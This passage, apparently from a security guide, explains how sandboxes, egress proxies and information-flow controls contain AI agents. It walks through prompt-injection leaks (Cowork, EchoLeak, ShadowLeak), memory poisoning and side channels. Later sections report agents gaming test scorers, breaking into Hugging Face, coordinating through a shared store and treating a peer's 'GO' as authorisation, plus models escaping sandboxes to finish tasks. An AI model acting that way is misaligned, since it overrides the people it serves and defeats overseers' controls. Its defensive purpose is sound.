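Either a file limit or a network limit would have stopped the theft of cloud credentials in Anthropic's February exercise. But an attacker who expected only one of these limits could get around it.

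An agent must be able to read the folder it is working in, and NVIDIA's team notes that such folders often contain access tokens for other services. If a developer has saved cloud credentials there, an injected script can read them without breaking any file rule. If the only limits are on files, the script can also send them out.

If the sandbox limits only network access, the script can't send the credentials itself. But it could change a settings file that another program later uses outside the sandbox. That program could then send the credentials over a connection the network filter doesn't cover.

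NVIDIA's team considers it mandatory to block connections to arbitrary sites, writes outside the working folder, and all changes to the agent's own configuration files, wherever they are. It recommends blocking reads outside the folder but doesn't require it. Treating reads less strictly makes sense if the network limit works, because a script that can read a secret but can't send it anywhere does much less damage.

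Some jobs need both private data and a network connection. Wang and Zheng suggest splitting such a job into stages with different sandboxes. At the shop, one stage could read the ticket export with no network access and output a list of parcel numbers. A second stage could contact the courier but would receive only that list. The kernel enforces the split, so it doesn't depend on the model following instructions. The developer would still have to check that the list contains only parcel numbers, because prompt injection could cause the script to include a customer's address.

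### What Anthropic's three products can reach

In May 2026, Anthropic published the designs it uses for three products. They give Claude very different amounts of access.

On the chat website claude.ai, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. Each session has a temporary file system, and the code cannot access files on the user's computer. A misled model can therefore damage the files in the session, but it has no permanent workspace. Anthropic's main concern with this design is to protect its own infrastructure and keep customers' sessions apart.

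Claude Code runs on the developer's own computer and works on real projects, so Anthropic uses an operating-system sandbox. Sandboxed commands can write only inside the project folder and have no network access unless the developer approves a destination. By default, however, they could read the entire computer except for certain denied directories, according to documentation from November 2025. Unless the developer had added the folder containing their cloud credentials to that list, only the network limit would have stopped a command from sending the credentials elsewhere.

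The sandbox in Claude Code covers only the commands that Claude runs, not everything the agent does. NVIDIA's team warns that in many coding agents the file editor, local MCP servers and automatic scripts run outside the sandbox. It advises developers to apply the sandbox's limits to all of them.

Cowork is a desktop agent for general office work. Anthropic doesn't expect Cowork's users to judge whether a command is safe, so Cowork runs code in a full virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. The machine can reach the folder the user selects and a folder of Claude's settings, but nothing else on the computer. The user's credentials stay in the computer's password store, and the machine gets a limited token for each session, which Anthropic can revoke separately.

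The selected folder is still at risk, though the user can reduce that risk by making it read-only or by allowing changes but not deletions. Anthropic found that the program has to follow any link in a file path before checking whether the path is allowed, because otherwise a link inside the folder could give access to a file outside it.

Anthropic later moved the agent's control loop out of the virtual machine but kept code execution inside. It also moved local MCP servers out, partly because some need to work with other programs on the computer. The virtual machine therefore doesn't restrict these servers. Anthropic treats them like any other software the user installs, and company administrators can decide which to allow.

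Cowork's virtual machine also prevents the company's own security software, which monitors office computers for attacks, from inspecting what happens inside it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring.

### How an egress proxy handles a connection

The shop's script needs the courier's server, so the shop can't simply cut off its network access. Egress control lets it reach that server and no other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes the usual arrangement, in which a proxy outside the sandbox makes connections on the code's behalf:

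1. The sandbox starts with no direct route to the internet. Its only way out is a local channel to the proxy.
2. The script asks the proxy for a connection to the courier's server and gives the server's name.
3. The proxy looks for the name on an allowlist. If the name is missing, the proxy refuses the connection or asks the user.
4. If the name is on the list, the proxy opens the connection itself and relays the data in both directions.

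The script can't change the list, because the proxy runs outside the sandbox, and it can't bypass the proxy, because direct connections fail. This can also break legitimate scripts. The built-in function for fetching web pages in Node.js, a common system for running JavaScript, ignores proxy settings by default, so a script that uses it may fail until the developer changes a setting.

Most web traffic uses TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS, so a simple proxy can see the domain name the script gives but can't read the data the script sends. Anthropic's guide warns that code can sometimes give an approved name but reach a different site, a technique called domain fronting.

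A stricter proxy decrypts the traffic, inspects it and encrypts it again before forwarding it. The shop could then let the script look up a parcel but not redirect one, even though both requests go to the same server. Programs in the sandbox must accept the proxy's certificate in place of the courier's, and the shop has to manage that certificate. The proxy also becomes more sensitive, because it handles all the traffic unencrypted.

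A computer has to look up a server's name to find its numerical address, and the lookup itself can carry data to whoever runs the name server. NVIDIA's team recommends permitting lookups only through designated servers. Sandlock looks up each approved name once, when the sandbox starts, and keeps the address, so an attacker who controls a name can't point it at a different machine while the sandbox is running.

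Vercel puts its network filter on the host, outside the virtual machine, so code that has taken over the virtual machine's kernel still can't turn the filter off. A filter inside the virtual machine would be easier to tamper with because it would share a kernel with the code it was meant to restrict.

### How a proxy can hold the secret

To look up parcels, the script needs the courier's key. If the shop puts the key in the sandbox, a compromised script can read it, and the attacker may be able to use it later from another computer. Storing the key in a password manager doesn't solve this if the application copies it into the sandbox. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that a secret placed in a sandbox is still exposed to the code running in it.

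A proxy can add the key after the request has left the sandbox. Willison explains how this works in Deno Sandbox, a commercial service for running code. Applied to the shop, the steps would be:

1. The shop gives the real key to the proxy and specifies that it is for the courier's server only.
2. The sandbox receives a placeholder, a meaningless string in the place where the script expects to find the key.
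3. The script writes an ordinary request to the courier and includes the placeholder.
4. The proxy checks the destination, replaces the placeholder with the real key and sends the request.

The script needs no changes because it uses the placeholder like any other key. If the poisoned ticket causes the script to print the placeholder or email it to the attacker, the attacker gets a useless string.

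A compromised script can still use the key through the proxy while the sandbox is running. If the courier's key allows the shop to redirect parcels, the script can send a request to redirect one, and the proxy will add the key. Limiting how the key is used requires checking each request, because hiding the key only prevents its theft.

When Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, an Anthropic proxy checks Claude's requests to save work to GitHub. The sandbox has a limited credential that works only with this proxy. The proxy verifies the credential, checks the contents of the request (for example, that Claude is changing only the branch assigned to it), and then attaches the real GitHub token.

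A proxy that replaces placeholders has to decrypt the traffic, which creates the certificate problem described above. Anthropic's guide offers a simpler alternative for services the agent uses often. The developer writes a tool that runs outside the sandbox and makes the authenticated request itself. The shop's script would pass a parcel number to the tool and get a delivery date back. Writing a tool for each service takes more work, but the tool can perform only one narrow task and needs no special certificate.

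Some credentials may have to stay inside the sandbox. In OpenAI's setup, the program that connects the sandbox to OpenAI needs a key, and code in the sandbox can read it. OpenAI limits the potential damage by making the key usable only for connecting environments.

### Keeping the agent outside the sandbox

A developer also has to decide where the agent runs. The whole agent can run in the sandbox, including the loop that calls the model and carries out its tool calls. In November 2026, Willison described an alternative called the external sandbox, which he developed with the research lab Prime Radiant. The agent stays outside and sends only its code into a dedicated sandbox.

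To demonstrate the pattern, they released three sandbox servers that accept the same requests. Users can configure Claude Code, Codex or another agent called Pi to run its code on one of these servers, and can switch to a different kind of sandbox without changing the agent. The sandboxes have an optional allowlist proxy that also replaces placeholder credentials, and users can change the proxy's rules while the sandbox is running.

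The software company Rivet (2026) gives several reasons for running the agent outside the sandbox. An agent needs a credential to call its model, and a script that the agent was tricked into running can steal that credential if both are in the same sandbox. Rivet also argues that permission checks should be outside the sandbox, because developers train coding agents to work around obstacles. And if the sandbox crashes, an agent inside it can't report the failure.

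The external pattern protects the agent from the code it runs, but it doesn't restrict the agent's other tools, so calls to those tools need to go through the gateway. If the shop's assistant runs outside the sandbox with a direct connection to the mail sender, a poisoned ticket can still make it send mail.

Letting a program outside the sandbox make exceptions also creates a risk. In Claude Code, such a program decides whether each command has to run inside the sandbox, and Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injection or a careless approval can get it to run a command outside. Cowork's original design avoided this problem because the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine and no outside program could grant an exception. An external sandbox would provide similar protection if the developer gave the agent no other way to run code.

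### Standard components and custom ones

Anthropic found that the standard parts of its sandboxes (hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp) had been dependable. They had withstood years of attacks before anyone used them to contain an agent. The part that failed, a proxy Anthropic had written for Cowork, let files leave through an approved address.

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of similar flaws in how Claude Code started up. In the most direct case, Claude Code read a project's settings and ran commands from them before asking whether the user trusted the folder. This flaw did not involve the sandboxing technology. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before using the settings.

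This is good evidence about where mistakes are likely, though it comes from one company's experience up to May 2026. Anthropic also mentions that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task, but doesn't explain which component failed. Even so, it is fairly clear that a small developer like the shop should use an established sandbox and proxy where it can, and spend its limited time reviewing the code that connects them.

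By contrast, *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) and InfoQ (2026) report that ordinary virtual machines no longer contain the strongest models.

### Airlock

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox for an agent that can break out of its container and take over the kernel of its virtual machine. The design also allows for a hostile host that may cooperate with the agent. A filter or credential store on such a host offers no protection.

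Airlock uses two virtual machines. The workload machine runs the agent and its tools, and the Airlock machine holds the access rules, the credentials and the log. Both are confidential virtual machines, meaning the processor's hardware and firmware prevent the host from reading their memory. The design uses Arm's version of this technology, with changes to the firmware and both machines' kernels.

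The workload machine has no disk or network card that it can use independently. It reads and writes files through a simulated file system and makes connections through a simulated socket. The Airlock machine operates both and checks every request. If a network destination is approved, it can also replace placeholder credentials with real ones.

If the shop's script takes complete control of the workload machine, it can turn off any security program there, but it still has to request each file and connection from the Airlock machine. The rules and the real courier key are in the Airlock machine's memory, which neither the script nor the host can read.

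The log is also meant to survive a later attack on the Airlock machine. A program there sends records of file accesses and connections to an outside ledger that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. Each new HTTPS connection waits until the ledger has stored its record. An attacker who takes over the Airlock machine can add false records but can't erase the earlier ones.

At the time of the tests, nobody could buy a processor with the Arm features that Airlock needs, so Abdollahi and colleagues used an emulator to check that the system worked and a small development board that imitated the missing hardware to measure its speed. They ran twelve tasks six times each, using OpenClaw with GPT-6.1 Sol, and compared Airlock with a version that kept everything in one virtual machine.

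| Average per task | One virtual machine | Airlock |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 85.7 s | 91.4 s |
| Time spent on local work | 15.5 s | 20.7 s |

Local work took 33% longer with Airlock, but total time rose by only 7% because the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model. Turning on the outside ledger raised the total to 95.0 seconds. The totals are rather noisy because the agent doesn't take the same steps on every run. Tasks that mainly used the disk finished 4% sooner with Airlock, but they also took fewer steps on average.

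Some operations slowed down much more. The channel between the two machines carried 51–70% less data per second than a connection within one machine. Most file operations were at most 14% slower, but the typical delay was 2.5 times as long when a program waited for each small write to reach the disk before continuing. A database might do that constantly, but the shop's chart script would write one file at the end.

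These tests measured speed, and Abdollahi and colleagues did not check whether the agent's answers were correct. They support their security claims by analysing the design rather than by trying to break it. The analysis assumes that the hardware, the firmware and the software in the Airlock machine all work correctly. Airlock adds about 12,600 lines of code, roughly three-quarters of it in those trusted parts. Anthropic considers new code of this kind the most likely place for flaws, so it would need a lot of outside testing before anyone relied on it against a capable attacker.

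Abdollahi and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. An agent working with a hostile host could still pass information through the timing of its operations. A service might accidentally return a credential in its reply, for instance by repeating the request. Airlock also doesn't prevent misuse of services that the rules allow. If the shop lets the script redirect parcels through the courier's server, Airlock will add the key to a fraudulent request and log the request.

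## How can data still leave through channels the design permits?

The designs described so far all deliberately leave some routes open, because a service with no input or output would be useless. The shop's script may contact the courier, the assistant may write to customers, and its replies appear on a staff member's screen. Every permitted route can carry private data as well as the data the developer intended.

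Data can still leave when a program is allowed to read from the web but not write to it. To read a web page, the program has to send the page's address, which can contain a customer's phone number. Whoever runs the server can record it. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats every web request as outgoing data. It cites some OpenAI agents that had read-only web access but still posted on a public wiki and exchanged messages with one another.

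### The Cowork leak

The allowlist on the egress proxy for Anthropic's Cowork had to include Anthropic's own server, because Cowork needs it to function. That server runs the model and also stores files for any customer who presents a valid key.

Anthropic learned of the resulting flaw from an outside party. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them with the attacker's key. The proxy checked only the destination, which was allowed, so the files went to the attacker's account. Keeping the user's credentials out of the virtual machine didn't prevent this, because the upload used the attacker's key.

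Anthropic's engineers, who had thought of the allowlist as a list of safe destinations, now describe each entry as a capability grant because it gives the sandbox every function available at that domain. Suppose the shop allows the courier's domain so that its script can track parcels. If anyone with an account there can book a delivery and add a note for the driver, a script manipulated by prompt injection could copy customer records into a note on the attacker's account. Code-hosting and file-storage sites carry the same risk, since an attacker can open an account on most of them in minutes.

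Anthropic added a second proxy, which runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's server can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. The proxy intercepts traffic to that server and passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects any other key. It also blocks request headers that would make the server fetch data from somewhere else. Like any filter inside a virtual machine, the proxy is easier to tamper with than one on the host.

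Leaks of this kind are hard to find afterwards because the log shows only a successful, authorised call. An approved server can also pass data on to an unapproved one. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reported that Vercel had not yet fixed a network-filtering flaw of this general kind in its sandbox.

### Why closing one route may not reduce the risk

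*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding which routes matter in a particular system. The analyst first maps how data moves through the system and lists what needs protecting. The system's owner then rates how bad it would be to lose the confidentiality, integrity or availability of each item. For each serious outcome, the analyst draws an attack tree showing the objectives an attacker must achieve and the possible routes to each. Finally, the analyst estimates how likely each route is to work, given the attacker's skill and the existing controls.

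An attacker can choose the easiest route to each objective but has to achieve all the objectives. If ℓ(r) is the likelihood of route r, the likelihood of the whole outcome is therefore

L = min over objectives (max over routes ℓ(r)),

and the risk is L multiplied by the impact.

Van hamme and colleagues apply this to a developer who runs a booking platform and uses OpenClaw to handle customer support email. A malicious customer emails an attachment containing hidden instructions, hoping to get other customers' records. The attacker has to mislead the model and then get the records out. If low, moderate and high count as 1, 2 and 3, both objectives and the impact score 3, which gives the maximum risk of 9.

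The developer then moves code execution into a container with no network access. Code can no longer send the records anywhere, so that route falls to 1. But the tool that sends messages runs outside the container. The agent's replies also reach the developer through the chat app Telegram, which automatically fetches any image in a message. If the image's address contains a customer's record, the app delivers the record to whoever runs the server at that address. With the code, message and image routes in that order, the risk is

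min(3, max(1, 3, 3)) × 3 = 9.

The container has closed one route completely, and the risk is the same as before. Each of the others needs its own control:

| Route | Effect of the container | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Code that opens a connection | Closes the route | No network access for the container |
| Email or another message | None, because the tool runs outside | An allowlist of recipients |
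| An image in a reply | None, because the chat app fetches it | Removing or rewriting addresses that contain encoded data |
| A link in a reply | None, but someone has to click it | The same |

With all these controls in place, every way of getting the records out scores 1, and the risk falls to 3. The model is still as easy to mislead, because it has to read customers' email.

These scores are expert judgements on a coarse scale, and Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that the analyst may miss a route. The score for the recipient allowlist looks optimistic for a support desk, because the attacker is a customer and the assistant has to write to customers. An allowlist would stop the assistant from emailing a stranger, but not from answering the attacker's own ticket with details of Ben's order. To prevent that, the shop needs to limit which records the assistant can look up for each ticket.

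### EchoLeak

The image route also existed in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used assistant that can read a company's email and documents. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the flaw, which the security company Aim Security found in January 2025. An attacker only had to send an employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve that email along with internal files. Hidden instructions in the email then led Copilot to put private details into the address of an image in its answer, and the employee's software fetched the image without the employee clicking anything.

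Microsoft had three defences against this. A classifier looked for injected instructions, a filter removed outside links from answers, and an allowlist limited the domains from which images could load. The email's wording got past the classifier, and the filter missed one way of writing a link. The allowlist blocked the attacker's domain but included a Microsoft service that fetched other addresses on request, and this service passed the data on. As in the Cowork leak, the approved domain belonged to the vendor and offered a function that whoever approved it had not taken into account.

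Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Security published it in June, and customers didn't have to do anything. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind. The flaw was in a real product, but Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer.

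According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now removes from incoming outside content both embedded images and the kind of link that the filter missed. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's prompt in some contexts, which is safer but may cause Copilot to miss relevant information. A vendor can also stop displaying links altogether. *Trust No AI* (2024) reports that Amazon did this to fix a similar leak in its business assistant, Amazon Q. The paper also describes an earlier Copilot leak that required the user to click a link. Researchers found the leak in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it in July.

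Cleaning up the displayed output doesn't help if the agent can fetch web pages itself. In a related demonstration called ShadowLeak, researchers attacked ChatGPT's Deep Research feature while it had access to a Gmail account. Hidden text in an email led the agent to visit a web address containing data from the inbox. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so an employer monitoring its own computers might have seen nothing. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests.

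### Tracking the data as well as the destination

Kim and colleagues argue that any fixed network allowlist is either insecure or too restrictive. Fetching a page from a public site is normally harmless, but it leaks private data if the address contains any. An allowlist can't separate these two cases because it can only permit or block the whole site.

Flowsh, which they developed largely at Microsoft, is a shell, a program through which an agent runs commands. It applies the same kind of labels as FIDES to whatever those commands do. Each command runs in a sandbox while a monitor in the kernel records which files it opens and a proxy records which servers it contacts. Flowsh then combines the labels:

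command's label = conversation ⊔ arguments ⊔ files opened ⊔ servers contacted.

The proxy checks this label before it forwards a request. Under the policy that Kim and colleagues tested, a request may go out if everything that influenced the command is trusted, or if the destination is allowed to read all the private data involved. A script that has read only public data can contact any site, but once it has opened a poisoned ticket and a file of customer orders, it needs a person's approval to contact a stranger's server.

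Kim and colleagues ran 17 office tasks three times each with GPT-6.2 Sol. They also ran 19 attacks on the same kinds of task, and assumed that once the attacker's text reached the model, the attacker controlled everything the model wrote. The "ideal approver" in the table rejected every call that the attack had influenced and approved all the others.

| | Tasks completed, ideal approver | Approval requests per completed task | Tasks completed, no approver | Attacks succeeding, no approver |
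|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 94.1% | 51 of 51 |
| Sandbox with fixed limits | 76.5% | 5.7 | 76.5% | 3 of 39 |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 58.8% | 0 of 40 |

On these tasks, Flowsh took roughly 25% longer than the unrestricted sandbox and used about 50% more tokens. It triggered far fewer approval requests, but without an approver it completed fewer tasks than the sandbox with fixed limits.

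Without an approver, Flowsh failed only on tasks that combined untrusted text with private data. It completed 6 of those 27 runs and all 24 of the others. The shop's tickets belong to the difficult group, since handling one usually means reading a stranger's message and a customer's order. With an ideal approver, Flowsh completed 21 of the 27 runs, with about two and a half requests per completed task.

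Flowsh also gives each server a single label. If a policy had allowed Anthropic's server to read the user's files, Flowsh would have let the Cowork upload through, because the user's account and the attacker's are on the same server. Separating the two accounts would still require something like Anthropic's token check.

### When the action itself reveals the secret

The leaks above sent the private data itself to the attacker, but a secret can also leak without being part of any message. Suppose a misled assistant contacts the attacker's server only if Ben's last order cost more than £1,000. The request contains no data about Ben, but the attacker learns something about his order from whether it arrives. Errors that occur only for certain values leak information in the same way, as do tasks that take longer for some customers than for others.

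Each yes-or-no observation reveals at most one bit, as in Trident's count. Fourteen observations are enough to work out a four-digit code, because they can distinguish 2¹⁴, or 16,384, possibilities and there are only 10,000 codes.

CaMeL's developers reported this limit themselves. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the developers demonstrated two working leaks in their system, one through an action that depended indirectly on a secret and the other through an error that the attacker could trigger. The developers also discussed a timing leak, which their implementation mitigates, and concluded that CaMeL "is vulnerable to side-channel attacks".

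*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) explains how CaMeL's tags can miss such leaks. Suppose a program changes a public variable only if a secret condition is true. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only when that branch runs. If the condition is false, the variable keeps its public tag, even though its unchanged value reveals that the condition was false. Computer scientists first described this problem in the 1970s.

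Another leak comes from the code around CaMeL's interpreter. When a run fails, an ordinary loop retries it, and CaMeL doesn't track information through that loop. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret. Garby and colleagues consider one bit per run unremarkable, but repeated attempts can reveal the entire secret.

The developers of FIDES chose to accept indirect leaks. Costa and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee called explicit secrecy. Take the sequence of actions from one run, *g*, and apply it to two sets of data, d₁ and d₂, that differ only in their private parts. If =ₗ means "agrees on everything public", explicit secrecy requires that

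d₁ =ₗ d₂ implies g(d₁) =ₗ g(d₂).

Under the guarantee, the agent's actions must not copy private data into a public place. But it doesn't cover how the agent chose those actions, so someone who can watch its tool calls may still learn a little about that data from its choices.

A stronger property, noninterference, also covers that choice, but Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive for an agent. Once an agent had called a tool that may read private data, it essentially couldn't call any tool that may write somewhere public. After looking up an order, the shop's assistant could not post even an unrelated public notice.

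### What a refusal can reveal

Blocking a call can also leak information, which *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) calls causality laundering. Suppose a misled agent tries to read a protected record and the application refuses. If the error is "permission denied" rather than "not found", the agent learns that the record exists and can report this in a message that contains nothing from the record. Ordinary data tracking misses the leak because the refused call returned no data to label. Detailed error messages, like those Progent returned in its tests, help an agent get back to its task but also give a misled agent more to report.

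Chinaei proposes a monitor that records each refusal and marks the next tool call as possibly influenced by it. A policy can then block that call if it would send data out. The monitor has no access to the model's reasoning, so it marks harmless calls too. It stopped the attack in all three test scenarios and added less than a millisecond per check, but three scenarios are too few to show how often it would interrupt normal work.

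Where possible, giving the same answer in both cases is simpler. The shop's fixed order query already does this, since it returns nothing whether the order doesn't exist or belongs to someone else.

### What it costs to reduce indirect leaks

Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, suggest a remedy for each kind of indirect leak. If a secret determines how many times a loop runs, the system can cap the number of passes, combine the requests into one, or switch to a stricter mode that blocks consequential calls or asks the user to confirm them. To prevent leaks through errors, a tool can return success and failure as ordinary values, and the program can follow the same steps after either. The system can prevent timing leaks by making every sensitive operation take as long as the slowest one.

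These remedies would make an assistant slower and less flexible, and the stricter mode would cause more interruptions. Tallam and Miller did not test how well the remedies work or measure these drawbacks.

Garby and colleagues measured how much CaMeL's existing policy checks, which still leave the indirect leaks described above, reduce task completion. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, CaMeL completed 18 of 48 runs with the checks on, about half as many as with them off. Better planning alone won't recover that loss, because the policies forbid some of the steps that the tasks require. Better planning does seem to reduce a separate loss, which comes from planning without seeing any data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* tested CaMeL without policies in a multi-agent system and found that CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest,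 Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

Garby and colleagues also built an alternative called LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. Its interpreter tracks labels through every step, including code that the model writes during a run. They gave a computer-checked proof that every program in the language satisfies a form of noninterference. The proof doesn't rule out information leaking through whether a program finishes.

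Garby and colleagues' agent, Randori, completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its checks on. In 1,296 runs under attack, only two attacks succeeded. In both cases, the user had told the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had changed the file. Randori's plans can explicitly endorse untrusted data, which lets it complete such tasks but also let those two attacks succeed. They proved that this endorsement doesn't weaken the protection of secrets. The benchmark's attacks don't test for indirect leaks, so the evidence on those comes from the proof.

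A shop would gain more by dealing with leaks through images, links and outgoing messages before indirect leaks, because a single image URL can carry a whole customer record, while an indirect leak reveals one bit at a time. A clinic would have more reason to worry about indirect leaks, because one bit can reveal whether a named person is a patient.

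## What goes wrong when people or trusted programs act on what a misled model wrote?

A misled model can do harm without sending any data out. Suppose the shop's code runner has no network access and can write to only one folder. A poisoned ticket leads the model to save a spreadsheet there with a supplier's bank account replaced by the attacker's. Every night the shop's accounts program, which runs outside the sandbox and can make payments, imports whatever is in that folder. It then pays the attacker the money owed to the supplier, even though nothing broke the sandbox's rules.

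In July 2026, the security company Pillar Security reported that agents in four coding tools (Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity) could write files inside their sandboxes that trusted programs outside later acted on. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, Cursor's developers released a fix, and OpenAI fixed a flaw in Codex and paid the researchers a bounty. Techzine adds that a problem common to three of the tools has been resolved. Google gave the two Antigravity findings a lower severity rating because it considered them hard to exploit, and The Next Web reported that Google had not patched them.

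Pillar disagreed with Google because the attacks only require a developer to trust a poisoned project. That objection seems fair, since programmers routinely open other people's projects. Pillar also argues that the damage an agent can do includes the effects of anything it writes that the host computer later trusts. By that measure, the shop's assistant can make payments through the accounts program even without a payment tool.

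### Settings that take effect before the user agrees

A software project usually contains settings for programming tools, and some of these settings can start commands, so opening a project may run code that its author chose. In the most direct of the Claude Code start-up flaws described earlier, a developer who downloaded a project only to review a proposed change could have run an attacker's command before agreeing to trust the folder.

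Anthropic fixed this by not reading the settings until the user accepts. Its engineers advise other developers to be as wary of opening a project or loading its settings as of a request from the internet. They give the same advice about connections from programs on the same computer, which developers tend to trust.

In those cases an outsider had written the settings, but a misled agent can write settings too. Waiting for consent doesn't help then, because the user agreed to trust the folder before the agent changed it. NVIDIA's rule that an agent must not change its own configuration files addresses only part of the problem, because the developer's editor and other programs may read settings from the same folder. Those files need protection too. A tool could also ask for consent again whenever a settings file changes, but the user would then have to answer more questions.

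### Memory that brings an injection back

Many agents save information for later sessions. Anthropic's examples are product memory, files of standing instructions, working folders, and the saved state of scheduled or long-running agents. If an injection gets into any of these, the agent reloads it each time it starts. A sandbox doesn't prevent this if the agent is meant to write there. TechTalks' *Why sandboxing OpenClaw doesn’t stop data exfiltration* (2026), reporting on flaws that the security firm Lasso found in NemoClaw, makes the same point about agents that attackers manipulate into rewriting their own instructions.

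Suppose the shop's assistant keeps notes on how to handle tickets. A poisoned ticket leads it to save a false note that a certain kind of refund no longer needs staff approval. The staff member who handles the ticket notices nothing odd, and the ticket is closed. The next morning the assistant loads the note along with the developer's instructions, and nothing in the prompt shows that its content came from a stranger.

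Persistence also gives the attacker more chances, because a small chance of success in each session adds up over many sessions. Filing many poisoned tickets has the same effect, but with persistence the attacker has to file only one, so the shop won't see a flood of strange messages.

Anthropic expects developers will increasingly need classifiers that inspect saved material when a session starts. These would probably catch crude injections. The false note about refunds is harder to detect because it contains no obvious command and looks like a fact an assistant should remember.

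Partitioning the memory gives firmer protection. Jing and colleagues suggest that partitioning may remain effective for longer than filtering prompts, and cite AgentSafe, a system that restricts which data agents can share. The shop could keep separate notes for each customer and load them only for that customer's tickets. An attacker's note would then affect only the attacker's later tickets. Staff would write the notes about general procedure. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent recommends file system controls to limit what an agent can write, which the shop could use to make the procedure file read-only.

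That would make the assistant less useful because it could no longer learn a better procedure from its own work, though it could still propose a change for a staff member to approve. The shop should also record which ticket each note came from. If a ticket later turns out to be malicious, staff can delete every note that depended on it instead of wiping the whole memory.

### When an agent's report gets more trust than its source

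A main agent can give untrusted text to a subordinate agent and receive a short report, much as in the dual-model pattern. Anthropic's Claude Code handles web searches similarly, giving the main context a summary of the results instead of the raw text. This lowers the risk because a summary usually leaves out most of what an attacker wrote.

The report becomes dangerous when the developer treats it as the company's own words. Anthropic warns that a subordinate agent's output becomes a new way to inject instructions if it is trusted more than raw tool results. At the shop, a policy might block refunds after the main agent reads a ticket but allow them after it reads another agent's report on the same ticket. An attacker would then only need wording that the summary keeps. In Cheng and Tsao's test, injected content reached the reader's summaries in well over half of cases.

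FIDES labels a report on an untrusted ticket as untrusted too, because passing text through another model never makes it more trusted. A policy can still accept a narrow answer, such as an order number, for a particular purpose.

An injection can spread to more agents in a larger group. Jing and colleagues attribute failures between agents to agents trusting each other's messages by default. They cite work in which one compromised agent passed malicious instructions to others through ordinary coordination, and note that the network's structure, its routing rules and any shared memory determine how far the damage spreads. Several defences add an agent that inspects the others' messages. Some researchers also try to identify which agent, message and step caused a failure, because a failure is hard to contain when its source is unknown.

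An inspecting agent is still a model that reads the suspect text, so a message should keep its untrusted label even if the agent approves it.

### Separate sandboxes with shared storage

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran in separate sandboxes, and OpenAI had not meant them to communicate. But they could all install software from the same package store, a server that downloads programs and keeps copies. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents began using the store as a message board by leaving files there for one another. An agent left the first message on May 12, asking others for a missing file. OpenAI rebuilt the store in early July after heavy traffic from agents crashed it. This wiped the board, but agents had set up a new one by July 8.

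Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behavior with Ryan Greenblatt of the safety group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board by July 13. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

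The new board started when an agent with an impossible task asked for help. The incident did not begin with an outside attacker's injection, and OpenAI says that no human directed the dangerous actions. Many of the agents were trying to fool the program that scored their tests, and they attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how that program worked.

Messages on the board still changed what agents did. One agent became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all assignments. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that traced back to it. In another case, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. A second agent, which had no authority to approve this, posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation and continued.

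The cryptographer Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins University draws a general lesson from this in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026). Security engineers tend to blame the laboratories' poor infrastructure, while alignment researchers doubt that any sandbox can hold a sufficiently capable agent. Green sympathises with both, but his own worry is that obedient agents may never leave their sandboxes and still carry out orders from someone with no right to give them.

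Green's evidence is that instructions left in the shared store changed the behaviour of agents in other sandboxes. Personal agents belonging to different people similarly share email, chat and documents. If a message could mislead one agent and get that agent to pass it on, it could spread like a computer worm. Green expects this to happen eventually even to Muse, Meta's personal agent, though Muse runs in a container, keeps credentials away from the model and has outside components that check its actions. Even with these protections, something still has to decide which requests are legitimate. He says OpenAI has shown that models will pass on self-replicating injections, but that nobody had yet seen one in the wild.

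The incident is strong evidence that separate sandboxes don't keep agents from influencing one another. The agents exploited flaws to reach the internet, but their messages travelled through a service OpenAI had deliberately made available to the sandboxes. The incident is weaker evidence for a worm, because many of these agents had the same goal. Wijk and colleagues found that they joined the attack partly because they thought the research would be useful and were inclined to help their peers. Assistants at two unrelated companies would have less reason to cooperate.

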